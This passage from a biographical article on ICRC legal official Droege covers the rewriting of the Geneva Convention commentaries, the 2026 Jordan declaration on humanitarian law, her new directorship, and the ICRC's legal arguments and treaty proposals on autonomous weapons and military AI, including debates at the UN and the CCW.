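The ICRC is also rewriting its commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, which explain the treaties article by article in light of later practice. Military lawyers and judges use them when the 1949 wording leaves a question open. The new commentary on the First Convention came out in 2016, before Droege headed the division. The volume on the Third, which covers prisoners of war, came out while she headed it, and she wrote a blog post about ten of the protections it discusses. In October 2025 she announced the volume on the Fourth, which protects civilians in enemy hands and in occupied territory. The sources do not credit her with writing any of the volumes.

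A second, diplomatic project is the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, which the ICRC launched in 2024 with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Droege posted on Bluesky about its meetings for Asia-Pacific states in the Philippines and for African Union ambassadors in South Africa. In October 2025 she shared the launch of a progress report based on consultations with 130 states. She was one of the initiative's public advocates, but her posts do not show what part she had in drafting or negotiation.

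In the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026), the founding states and the ICRC's president urged governments to send their most senior people to a closing conference. The conference took place by the Dead Sea in Jordan on 7 December 2026 and adopted a Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War on behalf of 133 states. According to *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the states agree that the main difficulty is carrying out the existing rules, not a shortage of rules, much as Droege had argued in the *Fletcher Forum*. They also promise to support impartial investigations and to keep the military use of AI under human control.

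The promise with the most practical effect is that states will review and adjust their support for warring parties according to how well those parties respect humanitarian law, and will do so consistently in every conflict. A government that sends shells to an army known to bomb hospitals would have to reconsider the deliveries. This is close to the duty to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, a duty Droege and David Tuck had written about years before.

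Reuters' *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026) reported that Israel and Myanmar had not signed. A UN investigation had just found that Israel committed war crimes in Lebanon, a finding Israel rejects, and a UN court had found that Myanmar's military committed genocide against the Rohingya, which Myanmar's government denies. Their absence matters less for the promise about allies, because that promise applies to the countries that supply weapons and money.

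### Director since 2026

By the time of the conference, Droege had become the ICRC's Director of International Law, Movement and Partnerships, the post she now holds. The ICRC's Assembly sets the organisation's strategy and appoints the Directorate, the executive body that carries it out, for four-year terms. A June organisation chart (ICRC, 2026) shows four directors under the director-general. One runs operations, two run support services such as technology, staff and finance, and Droege's post is the fourth.

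Her department consists of the legal division, policy and research, relations with the rest of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, and the archives and library. This work used to be split between two directors. According to the ICRC, Nils Melzer was responsible for law, policy and humanitarian diplomacy in the previous Directorate, while Olivier Ray was responsible for fundraising, relations with the Movement and partnerships. Another director now handles fundraising.

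As chief legal officer, Droege led the lawyers and worked under a director. Now the head of the legal division reports to her, and much of her work lies outside the law. According to the vacancy notice for her present post, the ICRC's *Director of International Law & Movement Partnerships*, the director's duties include making cooperation with national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies more reliable, shaping the ICRC's humanitarian policy and modernising its archives. As a member of the Directorate, the director also works with the president on the ICRC's strategy, and so has an influence over the whole organisation that a head of division lacks.

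She probably started as director on 1 July 2026. The notice gave a start date of June or July, and the previous Directorate had begun its four-year term on 1 July 2022. Her Bluesky profile still described her as chief legal officer when she posted on 12 June. The ICRC wanted the new head of the legal division to start on 1 July as well, but it is unclear whom it appointed.

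## Legal policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

Autonomous weapons are the main exception to Droege's view that the law of war does not need rewriting. The ICRC has called for binding new rules on them since 2021, when she was already head of its legal division. The papers that set out its position list no individual authors, so her part in writing them is unknown. Her own public statements include a speech to the UN Security Council in 2025 and an article on the ICRC's blog in 2026.

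### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure heat, movement, shape or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description called a target profile.

Some warships carry guns of this kind to stop incoming missiles. Once the crew switches the gun on, it fires at objects that its radar detects approaching at a missile's speed. It can do this with fixed rules and no AI. An operator can cancel the attack, and the risk to civilians is low because civilian aircraft rarely fly towards warships that fast.

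Suppose a soldier launches a drone that circles a village for an hour and dives at anyone who appears to be carrying a rifle. The soldier does not know whom it will kill, or where or when. The victim could be an enemy fighter, a farmer with a hunting gun, or a fighter trying to surrender.

The gun and the drone are both autonomous weapons under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the ICRC published in October 2025 and reissued that December. Landmines are also rudimentary autonomous weapons under this definition, because the victim sets them off. The definition excludes a drone that only steers itself or locks on to a tank its operator has chosen.

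An AI decision-support system leaves the decision to a person. For example, it might combine drone footage with intercepted calls and recommend buildings to bomb, which an officer then approves or rejects. An officer who has only twenty seconds to review each building is unlikely to reject many. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC warns that such systems can be unreliable and that people may rely on them too much.

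The position paper does not cover these systems, which the ICRC has addressed in separate recommendations to the UN. An army could therefore stay outside the proposed treaty's scope by having an officer approve each target on a screen, even if the approval had become a formality.

### What the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Unpredictable weapons are those whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. They likely include weapons that use machine learning, since some can change how they behave after launch, and certain drone swarms. Anti-personnel autonomous weapons are those designed or used to target people directly.

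The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons in several ways at once:

- They could attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- The user would have to limit how long they operate, over what area, and how many strikes they carry out.
- Armies could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
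- A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time, as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 leaflet for governments, the ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, so the gun on the warship could remain in use.

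### The legal reasoning

The argument starts from the fact that the law of war addresses people. Its rules on precautions, for example, apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can carry out technical tasks, but a commander must judge whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement.

Unlike with most weapons, a commander using an autonomous weapon may not know what he is attacking, so it matters when the attack legally begins. Lawyers disagree about this. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because no person takes part in choosing the target after that. It cites a 1996 treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine.

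If the attack begins at activation, the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. He must also allow for changes he can reasonably foresee. Nobody can do that for a drone that roams over a city for a day, but it is much easier for a weapon that operates for ten minutes over open sea. The ICRC therefore wants limits on where and how long such weapons operate and how many strikes they can carry out.

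The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on an old rule against weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The ICRC compares using a weapon the user cannot understand to firing blind. It applies the same reasoning to a weapon that is predictable in general but not in the conditions of a particular attack, for instance because the user does not know how well its sensors work in fog or under enemy jamming.

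The case against letting autonomous weapons target people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier stops being a lawful target when he is wounded or surrenders, which can happen in seconds. No gesture of surrender is valid everywhere. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Sensors may have difficulty distinguishing a man laying down his rifle from one about to shoulder it. Civilians are at least as hard to classify. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is taking part in hostilities.

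The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which may breach the ban on fighting without taking prisoners. These risks do not establish that every such attack would be unlawful, which is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty rather than relying on existing rules.

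Some objects are easier to identify as military targets. A tank is a military target by nature, but a civilian truck that carries troops to the front is one only while it does so. A weapon programmed to attack trucks of that type may hit a family fleeing in a similar one. A weapon that detects a particular class of submarine by its sound is much less likely to sink a merchant ship.

The same uncertainty affects the commander's judgement of proportionality, since both civilian harm and military advantage depend on where and when the strike happens. The ICRC accepts that a commander may sometimes consider several strikes together. If an air force sends autonomous weapons against the radars of one air-defence network, the value of each strike depends partly on the whole operation. The commander must justify unconnected strikes separately.

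The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to take precautions. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to cancel a strike, the law may require using a slower one that would allow cancellation and reduce the harm to civilians.

According to the paper, a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already lead states to many of these limits. The ICRC still argues for a new treaty, because governments disagree about what the existing rules require and a treaty would settle that. Governments that oppose a treaty can still cite the ICRC's view that existing law already demands much of what it wants.

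In a second paper, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC added concerns that go beyond the battlefield. It warned that police forces, armed groups and terrorists might acquire weapons that target people. A weapon that fires at a target profile is unlikely to meet the last-resort test that human rights law sets for police. Droege's early articles drew a similar line between combat and policing, although the working paper does not cite them.

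### Droege at the Security Council

In September 2025, Droege spoke for the ICRC as its chief legal officer at a Security Council debate on AI. Her speech, published as *UN Security Council*, has a broader scope than the position paper that followed a month later.

She began with the benefits and dangers of three military uses of AI. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets where the enemy has cut off communications, but AI makes it more likely that their users cannot understand, predict or control them. Decision-support systems can turn vast amounts of data into recommendations on whom to attack or detain within seconds. Because these systems are so fast and people tend to trust machines, commanders may end up simply approving the recommendations. She described algorithms deciding whom to detain as "Kafkaesque". In cyber operations, AI can find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's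 computers, but it also raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and escalation. She had written about that kind of damage in 2012, though not in connection with AI.

She then disputed the claim that AI will make war less harmful to civilians. She told the Council that promoters of new weapons have always made such claims. In the First World War they advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and in the 1980s they advertised blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. In her view, today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have caused widespread and indiscriminate devastation for civilians, because the new tools have made the destruction faster and more extensive.

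Her examples are a good reason to distrust the sales pitch, but they do not show that it is wrong this time. The devastation of recent wars is also weak evidence about AI, because commanders decide how many targets to strike and how much civilian harm to accept, and nobody knows how they would have fought without the software. A defender of the technology could say that it made individual strikes more accurate while governments chose to carry out more of them. Droege could accept that and still worry, since producing targets faster makes it easier to choose more strikes.

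She asked for oversight based on a realistic assessment of whether these systems are likely to comply with the law. She quoted the American general Omar Bradley, who in 1948 described a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". She ended by asking states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons as soon as possible, as the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had jointly urged. She also asked them to keep human control and judgement in all military AI decisions that endanger people's lives or dignity, and to hold structured discussions on this in both the Security Council and the General Assembly.

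The treaty request applies only to autonomous weapons. Droege had just described serious dangers from decision-support and cyber systems, but for those she asked for human control and further discussion, which is a much weaker demand.

The ICRC's leaflet of June 2026 repeats her point about sophisticated conflicts in almost the same words. Her speech expressed ICRC policy as much as her own opinion, and the two texts don't show who first wrote the sentence.

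Droege returned to the subject on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 15 October 2026, in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). According to its summary, states must establish rules on autonomous weapons. The article's opening words, as shown in the ICRC's index of the blog, refer to the extraordinary speed of AI development and to warnings from within the technology world. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had used similar warnings in a new joint appeal in August, arguing that states "cannot afford to remain passive" when the people who build the technology are asking for limits (Al-Monitor, 2026).

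### Objections

A December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review* argued that critics of autonomous weapons define them too broadly and misread the rule of distinction.

The ICRC's broad definition puts a landmine, a ship's gun and a drone that seeks out people in one category. The organisation defends this by arguing that the user of each gives up control over exactly what the weapon will strike, and it addresses the differences between them in its rules instead of its definition.

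The proposed limits work for the ship's gun but less well on land. They would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. Read literally, that would rule out an automatic system that shoots down missiles over a city to protect the people below. The ICRC paper describes supervised air defences as an example of existing restraint, so the ICRC presumably does not intend this result, but a treaty would need clearer wording.

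The dispute over distinction is about who must tell soldiers from civilians. The rule binds the people who attack, and an artillery shell cannot make that distinction either. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an area that holds only enemy troops, one could argue that he has already made the distinction. The ICRC agrees that the duty falls on people, but responds that an area without civilians may still contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom nobody may attack.

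The same is true of the area where a shell lands, so the ICRC needs another difference between shells and autonomous weapons. A shell arrives soon after the gunner chooses a place and a moment, but an autonomous weapon may wait for hours, and by then what the commander knew is out of date. This difference shrinks as the period of activation gets shorter. For a drone that is active for one minute over a trench its operator is watching, the argument from distinction is fairly weak. A complete ban on targeting people then depends more on the ICRC's other reasons, such as the risk that the weapons will spread and its ethical objection to machines making life-and-death decisions. The position paper leaves most of the ethical argument to earlier ICRC publications.

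Another objection is that the treaty talks are losing touch with what armies actually do. A December 2025 ICRC paper offers some support for this. In it, the organisation wrote that armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and that a ban would work best before anti-personnel versions exist. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, published in The Standard, that nobody was yet known to have used fully autonomous weapons against people.

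By November that was no longer true. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets and that the people who launched the drones knew everything in the selected area would be dead. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that an autonomous drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

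These cases strengthen the ICRC's warning about where the technology is heading, but they weaken a precedent it often cites, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. That ban succeeded because states agreed on it before armies used the weapons, and it is too late to do the same for drones that target people. The ban on anti-personnel mines is now the closer parallel. States first tried restrictions on mines in 1980, tightened them in 1996, and most then agreed to a full ban in 1997, after mines had already done enormous harm. Droege knew from her own campaign to save that treaty that some governments leave such a ban when they feel threatened.

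According to the Asser Institute's summary of the article (2026), Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the separate complaint that current proposals concentrate on keeping humans in control and fail to close the enforcement gap when no human is in control. The ICRC insists that commanders remain accountable, but its position paper expressly leaves aside how to hold them to account.

Pressure has also come from people who want a firmer line on attacks against humans. The draft government experts were discussing in August 2026 contained no ban on anti-personnel systems. It also omitted a clause from earlier versions that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to add both. But it also called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, which meant it was prepared to start talks without one of its two central bans and argue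 for it later.

On 3 December, a post on the ICRC's blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), urged states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. The ICRC already supports such a ban, so the disagreement can only be about tactics. A separate ban would be simpler and easier to explain to the public, but it would leave unpredictable weapons aimed at objects to another negotiation.

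### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called on governments to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. Negotiations had not begun by the summer of 2026, and the ICRC set its hopes on the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

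It asked the conference for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It wanted states to keep what the experts had already drafted, including a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, detailed requirements for human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions. On 18 November, during the conference, it issued another warning, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

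According to Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, the conference was due to last until 20 November, and governments had to decide there whether to begin negotiating binding rules. The United States and Russia have both resisted such rules.

The ICRC considers a non-binding agreement a poor substitute for a treaty. It argues that a treaty is needed because governments disagree about what existing law requires, and a non-binding text would leave each free to keep its own interpretation.

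It is unclear whether Droege took part in the conference. Other people gave several of the ICRC's main statements on the subject that autumn. Laurent Gisel, who heads the legal division's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, delivered the *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) on 14 October, the day before Droege's article appeared. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon or technology should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).
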